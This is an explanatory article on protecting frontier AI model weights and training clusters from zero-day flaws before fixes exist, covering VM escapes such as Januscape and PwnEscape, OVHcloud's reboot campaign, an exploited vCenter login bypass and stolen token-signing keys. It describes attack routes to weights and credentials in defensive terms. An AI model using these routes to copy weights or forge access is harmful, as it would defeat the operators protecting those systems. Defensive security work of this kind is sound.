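# Protecting AI Training Systems and Model Weights from Zero-Day Attacks Before a Fix Exists

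## Model weights, the systems that hold them, and the wait for a fix

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, run on large clusters of computers whose operating software contains unfixed flaws. Attackers sometimes find one of these flaws before anyone else does. Until a corrected version of the software is running on every affected machine, the operator has to protect the cluster some other way or take it out of service. Of everything worth protecting on the cluster, the trained model is the hardest loss to recover from.

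### Weights and checkpoints

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how attackers might steal weights, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, which a thief would still have to pay for, cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

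A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored at 16 bits, or two bytes. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a shift towards 8-bit formats, which would halve this to 1 terabyte. Transferring 2 terabytes takes almost two days at 100 megabits per second and about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. RAND still considers the size a help to defenders, who have a better chance of noticing or blocking a transfer that large. The model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

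Training also produces extra copies of the weights. Hardware in the biggest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, as Guo and Tomlinson note, and one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. The training software therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals, which holds the weights and whatever else the job needs to resume. With Adam, a widely used training method, that includes two running averages for every parameter, commonly at 32 bits each, which brings a full checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model to 10 terabytes or more. A thief needs only the weights, which in a late checkpoint are very nearly the finished model, and a long run can leave many such checkpoints on disk.

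Guarding the final file is therefore not enough. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around a good defence. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting weights, said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected that to become rarer. General data centre standards are not much help. Among other gaps, they do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

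A company can cancel a leaked password within minutes, but it cannot recall or disable leaked weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the developer's other safeguards are mostly lost at that point, because the thief runs the model where the developer cannot monitor it and can remove its built-in refusals with further training. Nevo said that whether the loss matters less as newer models overtake the stolen one depends on the worry. In a race between countries, the stolen model becomes outdated, although it might still save the thief years. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a better model elsewhere does not reduce that risk. By mid-2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked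 irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### One training job, three layers

Suppose a company is training a model on several thousand accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. In many data centres, each piece of the job runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. The virtual machine is called a guest, and the physical machine it runs on, together with its system software, is called the host. A program called the hypervisor isolates the guests on a host from one another.

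Without special hardware protection, an attacker who controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every guest on that machine, including any weights, data and passwords in it, and can change the guests' code while it runs. The weights spend most of a run in the accelerator's own memory, but the guest's software moves them in and out, so an attacker who can rewrite that software can use it to copy them. An attack that crosses from a guest to its host is called a VM escape, and Guo and Tomlinson include it among the threats to shared AI hardware. Where operators have it working, confidential computing would block much of the attacker's view of guest memory by keeping data unreadable to the host's software while the machine processes it.

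An attacker who compromises one host in a large training run may be able to get the whole model, even though the model is spread over many machines and each host usually holds only a slice of the weights. The guest on that host often also has the credentials the job uses to load and save checkpoints, which contain all the weights.

Some clusters have no hypervisor and run jobs on bare metal, directly on the machine's operating system, perhaps inside a container, which is a lighter form of separation in which all jobs share one operating system kernel. VM escape is then no longer a concern, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel needs no further step to control the machine. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a customer who rents a bare-metal server with full access may be able to tamper with its firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine. Such tampering survives reinstalling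 the operating system or replacing the disk.

Orchestration software assigns the pieces of a job to machines and gives each piece its permissions. Slurm does this in many clusters built on the supercomputing pattern and Kubernetes in many virtualised ones, while Ray spreads Python programs across machines. Control of this layer is usually more useful to an attacker than control of one host. The attacker can read the job descriptions, and often the credentials that go with them, and can start a new job with permission to read the checkpoints, which may look like ordinary work in the logs. The attacker can just as easily swap the code or data of a job that is waiting to run. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could use orchestration interfaces to intercept training data or manipulate weights. Administrators also control many hosts at once from a management console such as VMware vCenter,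 in which attackers have already exploited a flaw before it was fixed.

Storage is the remaining layer. Large AI data centres tend to keep their bulk data in object storage, which essentially supports two operations, storing an object and retrieving it. A running job also uses faster file systems on top of the object storage and disks inside the compute machines. An attacker's gain depends on where the data is encrypted and where the keys are kept. If the job encrypts its checkpoints before sending them to storage, and the keys are kept elsewhere, an attacker who controls the storage alone can copy only encrypted files. If the storage system handles encryption and decryption itself, the same attacker may well get readable weights. An attacker who takes over the key server still needs access to the encrypted files to get the weights.

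Encryption protects less against damage than against theft. An attacker who controls the storage can delete checkpoints or replace the latest one with an older one, even without the keys. If the attacker also has the keys, they can edit a checkpoint, and the training job will resume from the altered model after the next hardware failure. RAND's study covers only theft, not this kind of sabotage. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from Thiergart's task force, aims to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy.

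### Zero-days and the exposure window

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has released a fix. RAND uses the term more narrowly, for flaws that the vendor and the security community have not yet identified or mitigated, and treats attacks on reported but not fully patched flaws as a separate type. The exposure window matters more to an operator than the label. It opens when attackers can first exploit the flaw and closes when the fix is running on the operator's own machines. The operator's options differ across the window's four stages.

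At first, attackers are using the flaw and defenders don't know it exists. Defenders can't switch off a feature they don't know is dangerous, so only general defences can help: few permissions, separate networks, limits on how much data can leave, and monitoring that picks up odd behaviour whatever its cause. This stage can last years. RAND cites its own 2017 finding of a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its detection by an outside party. It also cites a Google count showing that researchers have caught an average of 30 zero-days a year in actual use since 2014, which is a lower bound because some escape detection. There is little reason to expect AI clusters to do better than average. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. He said that GPU firmware mostly went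 unaudited and that the tools for training runs depended on sprawling collections of other code.

Once the flaw becomes known, a patch can still take anywhere from days to months, according to NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*. RAND reports that Microsoft took months to patch the ProxyNotShell flaw properly, while attackers were exploiting it on a large scale. During the wait, the operator can now target the flaw itself by disabling the vulnerable feature, cutting the number of people and machines that can reach it, isolating the affected system or shutting it down. Speed matters because, as NIST observes, risk usually rises once a flaw is public and more attackers write exploits for it. It also makes sense to search the logs for earlier break-ins, since blocking the flaw does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

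A fix can also exist in the source code before anyone ships it. This happens mostly with open-source components, because corrections are published before suppliers have built and tested their own versions. An operator with the right engineers can compile the corrected code at once and take on the testing that the supplier has not finished. Operators can't do this with a closed product, so the measures from the previous stage have to stay in place. Attackers can also read the public correction and learn where the flaw was. The PixieFail flaws of January 2024 illustrate the delay. They were in open-source start-up code that many hardware makers had built into their products. Each maker had to supply its own fix, and according to RAND the flaws became public before all of them had done so.

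In the last stage, the maker has released a fix but the operator has not installed it. The flaw is technically no longer a zero-day, but the machines are as exposed as before. NIST lists ordinary reasons for the delay: the operator may have to test the patch, wait for a scheduled outage or update other software first. Operators may also be inclined to postpone a patch that would interrupt a training job lasting weeks. They can instead stop the job at a checkpoint and restart it on patched machines, or move the work off a few hosts at a time. Live patching, which changes the code of a running kernel without restarting the machine, is sometimes possible. Delay at this stage can lead to serious harm. RAND notes that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a program on an employee's home computer for which a patch had existed for more than two years.

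Real cases don't always follow this sequence. A researcher may report a flaw privately before any attacker finds it, so nobody exploits it until it is public. A patch may fail to correct the flaw, leaving the operator waiting for a fix again. A cluster with several suppliers can be in different stages at once for the same underlying bug.

### Temporary mitigation

A temporary mitigation reduces the risk from a known flaw without correcting the faulty code. The term covers everything an operator does about the flaw before a fix arrives, short of removing or stopping the affected software. A typical example is a firewall rule that keeps outsiders away from a vulnerable service. NIST calls its planning scenario for this situation emergency mitigation, and lists mitigation as one of four responses to a flaw. An organisation can also accept the risk, transfer part of it to someone else (by buying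 insurance, for instance) or avoid it by removing the vulnerable system. Transfer does little to protect model weights, since an insurer can pay money but cannot recover a stolen copy.

Security standards call a measure of this sort a compensating control. NIST's glossary defines compensating controls as those that an organisation uses in place of controls in a standard baseline, and that "provide equivalent or comparable protection". A firewall rule may make a flaw harder to reach, but whether the result is comparable to having no flaw depends on who can still get past the rule and what lies behind it. NIST says that only a patch, an update or an upgrade can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing functionality. It also tells organisations to keep checking that a substitute measure is still in place, because people switch such measures off.

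### RAND's levels and attackers

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each.

| Security level | Attacker class | Operations the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
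| SL2 | OC2 | Most opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | OC4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions, which can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | OC5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, a handful in all |

The wording is more cautious for the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely" stop its attackers, while one "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would do the same, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore based on informed judgement and have not been measured. Thiergart estimated in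 May 2025, from her own impressions, that most frontier companies were between completing SL2 and reaching SL3.

Zero-days account for much of the difference between the attacker classes. RAND argues that many ordinary defences can stop an attacker who has two zero-days but fail against one who has fifty. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A single unfixed flaw is useful but not essential to such an attacker, while it may be a criminal group's only way in.

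### Three positions

There are three broad views of what an operator should do while waiting for a fix. The first is to apply temporary measures to the flawed component, keep the cluster running, and install the fix when it comes. The second is to design the system in advance so that one exploited flaw cannot release the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose doing this with isolated zones and a physical cap on outgoing data, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such a design for purpose-built facilities that run finished models. The third is to disconnect the affected systems, or stop the work on them, until the fix is in place.

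These positions differ on whether temporary measures last until the fix arrives, and on which attackers they are too weak to stop and which assets they are too weak to protect even while they last.

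## Temporary mitigation of virtual machine hosts

The main reason to mitigate a flaw and keep running is that such flaws are frequent. In March 2026 a memory flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, became public after an embargo that Solar Designer (2026) described on a security mailing list. Januscape, a second flaw in the same part of KVM, followed in July, as did an escape from VMware's ESXi hypervisor. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* describes another KVM escape, known by September. PwnEscape, a flaw in Linux's networking code, became known in October. An operator who shut down every Linux host after hearing of PwnEscape and waited for a packaged fix could have lost most of that month. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that the cloud company Vercel confirmed the flaw on 3 October. Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on fixes at the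 end of the month, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

The rule of thumb is therefore to reduce exposure, keep the hosts running and patch when possible. The advice in NIST's patch management guide is similar. NIST treats patching as preventive maintenance, with some downtime as a normal consequence. It advises organisations to group machines with similar needs and plan ahead for each group. For emergency mitigation, it recommends having tools ready to disable functions quickly and restore them once the patch is installed.

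The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is stricter, but only about flaws that attackers have already used. It lists these in a catalogue, and its 2021 directive required civilian federal agencies to deal with each one by a set date. The usual entry told them to apply the vendor's mitigations, or to stop using the product if there were none. According to the security company Corgea (2026), CISA listed a Linux kernel flaw on 27 August 2026 and marked it for forensic triage, which presumably means looking for past break-ins as well as patching. The catalogue doesn't bind private AI companies, and it gives little warning about a flaw like PwnEscape, for which Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* found no confirmed attacks.

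### What an operator can change on a host

Switching off the vulnerable feature is often the easiest measure. For Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), that feature is nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. A host has to track which part of its physical memory each guest's memory occupies, and modern processors do most of this in hardware. When a guest uses nested virtualisation, however, KVM falls back on older code that keeps a second copy of the guest's memory tables. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that most deployments never run this code and that it went 16 years with minimal review. Certain changes to the tables leave KVM using a page of memory that it has already released, and a guest can exploit this to crash the host or possibly take it over. Turning nesting off prevents the guest from reaching the faulty code.

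Disabling nested virtualization on a busy host is disruptive. The setting takes effect only when KVM reloads, so the instructions in Arnold (2026), *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, begin with stopping every virtual machine on the host. This interrupts the guests about as much as a reboot would, so the measure makes most sense when no fixed kernel is available. On 11 July, five days after disclosure, Arnold still listed the fix as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases in his table. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) told users of Talos Linux, a system for Kubernetes clusters, to mitigate at once because no Talos release yet included the corrected stable kernels of 4 July. OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing, also recommended disabling nesting where patching had to wait, though operators who had never enabled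 it did not need to act.

Operators can also reduce the attack surface by removing virtual devices, because the host runs the code behind each one, such as a guest's network adapter or graphics card. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an escape through the graphics device in QEMU, a program that many KVM hosts use to supply devices to guests. A training guest rarely needs a virtual screen, and removing it requires only a restart and the loss of the graphical console. A network adapter is harder to remove because a guest without one can't take part in distributed training. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) concerns the standard fast adapter on ESXi. The operator may be able to substitute a slower virtual model. Giving the guest direct access to a physical adapter also avoids the host's emulation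 code, but it ties the guest to that machine. VMware learned of the flaw on 2 June and the advisory appeared on 29 July, with an update available, so most operators had no particular reason to change the adapter during those 57 days.

Live patching avoids the restart. The operator loads a corrected version of a function into the running kernel and redirects calls from the old version to it, while the guests keep running. Someone has to prepare the patch for that exact kernel, and the method doesn't suit some fixes, such as those that change the layout of data already in memory. Live patches may also be unavailable for some distributions. In the forum thread *KVM exploit CVE-2026-53359 Januscape, hypervisor crash with guest root potential*, one hosting provider reported that the commercial service KernelCare already had live patches for Januscape, and another replied that there were none yet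 for AlmaLinux 9.

Operators who build their own corrected kernels could start unusually early with Januscape. According to the hosting company Claranet (2026), the correction entered the main Linux source on 19 June, 17 days before the public announcement. Besides compiling the kernel, which is the easy part, their engineers have to backport the correction, which means fitting it to the older kernel version that the hosts run, and test the result. On bare-metal AI machines, they may also have to rebuild the drivers for the accelerators and the fast network. An early correction can also be incomplete. Januscape was itself a hole that remained after an earlier fix to the same code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute.

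The host must still reboot to run the fixed kernel, but live migration can spare its guests the reboot. The host copies a guest's memory to another machine while the guest runs, pauses the guest briefly to copy whatever has changed, and lets it resume on the new host. Once all the guests have moved, the operator can reboot the old host and return it to service. ServerPoint, a hosting company, patched its hosts for Januscape this way with no reboots for customers. It did not have to move the guests' disks, which sit on shared storage. Live migration needs spare machines with compatible processors, and it can't repair a guest that an intruder on the old host has already altered.

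Operators can give sensitive jobs their own hosts without knowing what the flaw is. An attacker who rents or breaks into another guest then has no direct route to the job's host. This leaves some capacity idle, and the job has to be moved, which may interrupt it. The separation does not stop an attacker who gets into the job's own guest, for instance through a poisoned software package. For an AI company, the most worrying guests on a shared host may be its own sandboxes, which run code written by models. Firerun describes Vercel's sandbox product, for example, as running AI agents' output in small virtual machines. Operators can keep such sandboxes off any host that handles weights even before a flaw appears.

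### Januscape at OVHcloud

The French cloud provider OVHcloud had to choose among these measures for tens of thousands of hosts and about a million guests. Its account, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patching campaign*, is unusually open about the options the company rejected. OVHcloud received the alert on the afternoon of 7 July, a day after disclosure. A public exploit could crash a host, which took about two minutes in OVHcloud's test. The company knew of no public exploit that could take over a host, but it expected one.

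OVHcloud quickly ruled out waiting for official kernels, because someone else would then decide how long its hosts stayed exposed. It ran Debian kernels, so Ubuntu's delay doesn't show how long OVHcloud would have waited, but the delay makes its concern look reasonable.

OVHcloud objected to live patching on both security and stability grounds. Live patching would have had to be enabled in the kernel configuration, and a kernel that allows changes to its own running code is less hardened and makes a compromise harder to detect. A faulty live patch could also have destabilised the whole fleet. These are real drawbacks, though other operators evidently accept them, and a live patch might have protected hosts that otherwise waited a week or more for a reboot. OVHcloud doesn't mention that if its running kernels lacked support for live patching, as its wording suggests, adding that support would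 itself have required a new kernel and a reboot. Operators therefore have to decide before an emergency whether to enable live patching.

Disabling nesting would have blocked the exploit, but OVHcloud couldn't see which customers relied on nesting, so it couldn't predict what would break. OVHcloud also needed nesting for live migration, probably because a guest that started with nesting available can't safely move to a host without it. An AI company that runs its own guests can better predict what would break, because it can find out which guests use nesting.

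Live migration of every guest would have been the least noticeable option for customers, but OVHcloud estimated that copying a million guests between machines would take months, and it wanted to protect customers within days. It used live migration only for a small number of critical systems, including more than 4,300 database guests, which it moved one at a time.

OVHcloud chose to backport the fix and reboot all its hosts. Its engineers delivered the first patched kernel that Tuesday evening and confirmed that the exploit no longer crashed a host running the new kernel. The executive committee approved the plan that night, without seeking each customer's consent. Reboots began on Wednesday in Sydney, which had few hosts and where the local night coincided with European office hours. The company started with its cheaper virtual private servers because each host carried more guests and because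 it thought those customers were very likely to try the exploit. Software paused a wave of reboots if more than 15 hosts were down at once in a large region, or more than 5 elsewhere. Where possible, it also avoided rebooting two hosts together if they held parts of the same customer's project.

OVHcloud ran into many problems during the reboots. Guests failed to start after the first European reboots because two pieces of management software conflicted. Several guests across three clusters had corrupted data, probably because a forced reboot had interrupted a disk write, and OVHcloud then gave guests 60 seconds to shut down. In Paris, the programs that manage guests and networks blocked each other for about two hours. On the first night, roughly 20 to 30 of 6,000 hosts needed help to come back up, some because of failed memory or bad firmware settings. Many customers got no warning, including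 nearly 90,000 in one region. OVHcloud had at first held back a public status page to avoid revealing the order of the reboots.

OVHcloud describes this as a one-week operation, but its timeline runs to 19 July, eleven days after the first reboots. A typical host had no temporary mitigation against a takeover until its turn to reboot. OVHcloud had installed the patched kernel on disk across the fleet in advance, so any host that crashed would restart with the fix. This was a good defence against the crash exploit, but an attacker who quietly took over a host would have had no reason to crash it. OVHcloud mentions no such attack, and says it will need to repeat the procedure for future kernel flaws and do it better.

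Smaller providers could move faster. Cyso Cloud's *Preventive emergency maintenance on our cloud platform* dates the company's maintenance to 7 July, the day OVHcloud received the alert. For Talos users, Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) later announced a release with a corrected kernel, which removed the flaw whether or not nesting was enabled.

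### PwnEscape before anyone named the faulty code

OVHcloud had a great advantage in July because a fix already existed, whereas PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was announced before there was one. The researcher Paulos Yibelo found the flaw through a competition that Vercel (2026) ran from 18 August to 1 September, offering up to $1 million in total for escaping its sandboxes. Vercel's chief executive confirmed the result on 3 October and called it a KVM zero-day. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* noted at the time that the vulnerable code and the affected versions were unknown.

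| Event in 2026 | Januscape | PwnEscape |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw's existence becomes public | 6 July | 3 October |
| Developers accept a fix | By 19 June | 8 October |
| The fix enters the main Linux source | 19 June | 14 October |
| Technical details become public | 6 July | Mid-October |
| Distributions ship it | Ubuntu's fix still pending on 11 July | Debian, Proxmox and Amazon Linux done by the end of October; Red Hat partly; Ubuntu and SUSE still working |

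The name "KVM zero-day" misled operators because the flaw was in how Linux handled guests' network packets, not in KVM. A host often finishes a guest's network packets by filling in a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. The guest tells the host where to put the number, and Linux didn't check these instructions well enough. A guest could make the host overwrite part of a packet that the host had already inspected, and then send out neighbouring memory along with the packet. An operator who responded on 3 October by disabling nested virtualisation, which had worked in July, would have interrupted the guests without blocking the attack.

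From 3 to 8 October, an operator without inside information could only use measures that work against escapes in general. The most useful was moving untrusted guests away from sensitive ones, since the attacker has to be running code in a guest on the host. An operator could also have stopped accepting new outside workloads for a few days, removed unneeded passwords and keys from the hosts, and treated any unexplained host crash as a possible attack. Watching for crashes had some chance of working, since Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the researchers crashed a server during their own tests. Further confining the program that runs each guest was also worthwhile. When Yibelo later demonstrated a full takeover, he ran Firecracker, the software behind Vercel's small virtual machines, as the host's administrator and without its "jailer". According to iTnews, production systems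 aren't meant to run that way, and the jailer limits what an attacker can do after taking over the Firecracker process.

An operator could also have spent the five days preparing to install a fix by recording the kernel version on every host, rehearsing a kernel build and emptying some spare machines. Asking suppliers what they knew was also worthwhile. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* reports the researchers' statement that Vercel identified and notified other affected providers, so some cloud companies may have started work before their customers heard any details.

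An operator shouldn't count on five days of secrecy. Cybernews's early suggestion that the lack of detail probably limited the immediate risk now looks optimistic. Adel Ka of Perplexity AI later said that his team had rediscovered the flaw in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty notice. They used an AI assistant and a one-word hint, "VirtIO", the standard interface through which many guests exchange data with their host. The claim is Ka's own, and Yibelo added that the search became much easier once the discussion had reached public mailing lists. According to Clubic, Yibelo's team had found the flaw in three days with less than $700 of AI model use.

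The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the demonstration against Vercel's live sandboxes only read host memory, and that code execution on the host happened in the lab. For a company guarding weights, the leak mainly threatened the credentials that unlock them, because each packet leaked only about 32 bytes. At that rate, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take more than 60 billion packets, even if every one returned useful data. A 256-bit encryption key, however, is exactly 32 bytes long, and a password can be shorter.

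From 8 October an operator could build its own kernel with the fix, as OVHcloud had done in July. Operators who waited for packages had to choose a stopgap once the details were public. Clubic, citing the German outlet Heise, reports that the hosting company Netcup began rebooting its hosts to apply the fix, while Hetzner put in a temporary protection based on eBPF, a system for loading small, checked programs into a running Linux kernel. Such a program can discard malformed packets before they reach the faulty code, without a reboot. However, Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* uses a flaw in the PHP programming language to argue that outsiders can probe a new filter rule, see what it blocks and work out the underlying flaw. Fastly was criticising another vendor, and its argument applies mostly to filters deployed before disclosure. By mid-October a filter could reveal little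 that was not already public.

The fix may not be the last one, so operators who rebooted in October may have to reboot again. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the developer, Michael S. Tsirkin, calls the fix an additional safeguard and plans a broader check of the data that guests supply.

### Long training jobs

OVHcloud staggered its reboots so that a customer with virtual machines on several hosts would never lose all of them at once. But for a large training run, it is better to reboot all the hosts together, because losing one machine can stop the rest anyway.

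In an illustrative job, 4,000 accelerators run eight to a host, the job saves a checkpoint every hour, and a restart takes 30 minutes. An unplanned stop loses an average of half an hour of work plus the restart time, for a total of 4,000 accelerator-hours. If the operator saves a checkpoint first and then reboots all 500 hosts in parallel, the loss falls to about 2,000 accelerator-hours, or $6,000 at $3 per accelerator-hour, plus the time for the reboot itself. Rebooting ten hosts at a time, with a restart after each batch, would mean 50 restarts and cost around $300,000. Both sums are small compared with the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, so an operator with a tested fix ready has little reason to wait until the run ends.

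Operators may not be able to avoid the restart through live migration. They often attach accelerators directly to a guest for speed. Most of the job's working state is then in the accelerators' memory, which the hypervisor has no general way to copy to another machine. Some products can migrate guests that use virtualised accelerators, so it is worth checking in advance. Otherwise, operators have to save a checkpoint and restart the job on repaired hosts. Live patching is more attractive here than it was for OVHcloud because it keeps the job running and does not disturb the accelerators.

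The problems OVHcloud had can also occur on training hosts. If hosts fail to come back after a reboot at the rate OVHcloud saw on the first night, a job running on 500 hosts will lose about two, and without spares the whole job will have to wait for a technician. Rebooting while a checkpoint is being written could corrupt it, so the operator should confirm that the newest checkpoint is complete and keep the previous one.

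Putting the patched kernel on disk in advance also works better for training than it did for OVHcloud. Hardware failures interrupt a large job often enough that the operator can reboot every host during the next one, which makes that interruption only minutes longer. Waiting for a failure is suitable when outsiders can't easily reach the flaw. If untrusted guests share the hosts and a working exploit is public, the operator should save a checkpoint and reboot right away.

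## Temporary mitigation of management consoles and cluster software

An attacker who escapes from a guest controls one host and has to repeat the work to reach the next, but an administrator session on the management console gives control of every host. The attacker needs no further flaw, because the console's ordinary functions let an administrator copy a guest's disk, attach the copy to another machine, or save a snapshot, which is a copy of a guest's state at one moment. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Critical VMware vCenter flaw actively exploited in 47 countries* that an attacker on vCenter controls "every virtual machine, every host, every snapshot". *CISA Confirms BRICKSTORM* summarises CISA's findings that Chinese intruders took over vCenter consoles, created hidden virtual machines and stole cloned snapshots to extract credentials.

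On a training cluster, the most valuable thing in such a copy is probably the job's checkpoint credentials, which an attacker can often also get by taking over Kubernetes or Slurm.

Running guests don't depend on the management console. IT-Administrator's *Admin ohne Passwort* notes that workloads stay up during a vCenter update and only management is interrupted. An operator can therefore cut nearly everyone off from the console for weeks, or even switch it off, without stopping a training run. During that time, administrators can't create or live-migrate guests.

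### The vCenter zero-day of 2026

By July 2026, vCenter had appeared ten times on CISA's list of exploited flaws, according to the security company Rapid7. In November, operators learned of another vCenter flaw, CVE-2026-123890, which attackers had been using since at least early September. Google and its incident-response company Mandiant found it while investigating break-ins, according to Help Net Security's *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)*. They attribute the attacks to Armory Castle, a group they suspect of spying for China. Cyber Security 360's *VMware vCenter, zero-day sfruttata da settembre* (2026) cautions that this attribution is an intelligence assessment, not public proof that a government was responsible.

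The flaw was in vCenter's directory service, which holds the administrators' accounts. Some values in the service's login procedure were predictable, so an attacker who could reach it over the network could work out the session key and log in as the main administrator without a password.

Before attacking vCenter, Armory Castle exploited a different zero-day in BeyondTrust Remote Support, an appliance that support staff use to log in to other machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *China Espionage Actor Actively Targeting Critical BeyondTrust Flaw* (2026) dates that step to August and reports that the group tried to extract the appliance's stored credentials. The group also gave a compromised account permission to open sessions on other systems. From there it moved to an internal Linux appliance with no endpoint detection software (programs that monitor a machine for signs of attack) and used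 a purpose-built tool called BONESAW against vCenter.

They then logged in to an ESXi host and copied the Active Directory database, which holds an organisation's Windows accounts, from a Windows guest's virtual disk. Help Net Security reports that the stolen files probably left through the BeyondTrust appliance. The attackers didn't have to break into the Windows guest, and they could have read a training guest's disk the same way unless the guest had encrypted it.

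The vCenter server was up to date. On 29 July Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed an earlier login bypass in the same directory service, and Google found from logs that the group ran BONESAW in early September against a server with that fix. Mandiant has evidence that the group knew of the new flaw before the July disclosure. BONESAW carries a build date of 13 July, though its makers could have altered it. If the date is right, the group had a working exploit more than four months before Broadcom released a fix for the new flaw on 19 November.

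Throughout that time, operators were in the first stage of the exposure window and could not know which component to protect. *Chinese Espionage Group UNC3886 Found Exploiting CVE-2023-34048 Since Late 2021* (Marvi, Chew and Boonyakarn, 2024) describes an earlier, longer exposure to another vCenter flaw, which the group had exploited since late 2021 and VMware did not patch until October 2023.

Broadcom offered no workaround for the vCenter flaw, but it released the fix with the announcement, so the lack of a workaround affected only operators who couldn't update immediately. The update needed a full maintenance window, according to Network Security Magazine's *Critical VMware vCenter Flaw (CVSS 9.8) Lets Network Attackers Bypass Authentication* (2026), and some of the fixed versions blocked a later upgrade to version 9.1.1 of VMware's cloud suite. Because the guest virtual machines keep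 running during the update, neither drawback is a strong reason to delay it.

More seriously, Broadcom's advisory did not mention the attacks, so an operator who read only the advisory would have patched but had no particular reason to look for an intruder. Google published its findings the same day, and CISA listed the flaw on 20 November with a federal deadline of 23 November (Networks Asia, *Weekly Security Brief*, 2026).

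Five days after the fix, Broadcom patched another login bypass in the directory service, the third since July, and again offered no workaround. iTnews' *VMware fixes third vCenter auth bypass days after patching exploited flaw* (2026) reports that vCenter 9.0 and 9.1 needed a second update, while a single 8.0 release fixed both flaws.

Postponing such updates to the next monthly maintenance slot is dangerous. Broadcom's July advisory covered a second vCenter flaw, and the German firm Quirso saw the first compromised systems five days later. About 95% of the 361 victim addresses had appeared by the seventh day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure*. Exploitation of the November flaw may spread similarly. Clubic's *VMware : une faille critique exploitée depuis septembre* relays a report that someone on a criminal forum is offering an exploit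 for $30,000.

### Stolen signing keys

Installing the patch could not undo the attackers' earlier theft of data, the most useful of which was a key for signing login tokens. When an administrator logs in to vCenter, its Security Token Service issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is. Other services accept the token if its signature is valid. According to VMware's documentation, the Security Token Service signs with a private key, and vCenter keeps the signing certificates in its directory service, which is where the flaw was.

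Anyone with the private key can use their own computer to sign a token for any user. The forger skips the login step, so passwords and multifactor authentication don't stop the attack. Security researchers call this technique Golden SAML, after the format of the tokens. *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) describes the same technique against Microsoft's login system, so it is not limited to VMware. Armory Castle had a separate tool for it, SAWSNAKE.

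The signing key was one of several things that still worked after the patch:

| What the attackers took or added | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| vCenter's token-signing key | Replace the key and its certificate, make every service stop trusting the old ones, and close open sessions |
| A new administrator account | Delete it and review every change made through it |
| vCenter's master key and database password | Replace both, along with the host passwords stored in the database |
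| An SSH key on the hosts' root account | Check each host separately, remove unknown keys and change the root password |
| The Active Directory database | Reset privileged passwords, and reset the domain's own ticket-signing secret twice, because the domain also accepts the previous one |
| Access to credentials in the BeyondTrust appliance | Replace every credential that the appliance stored or passed on |

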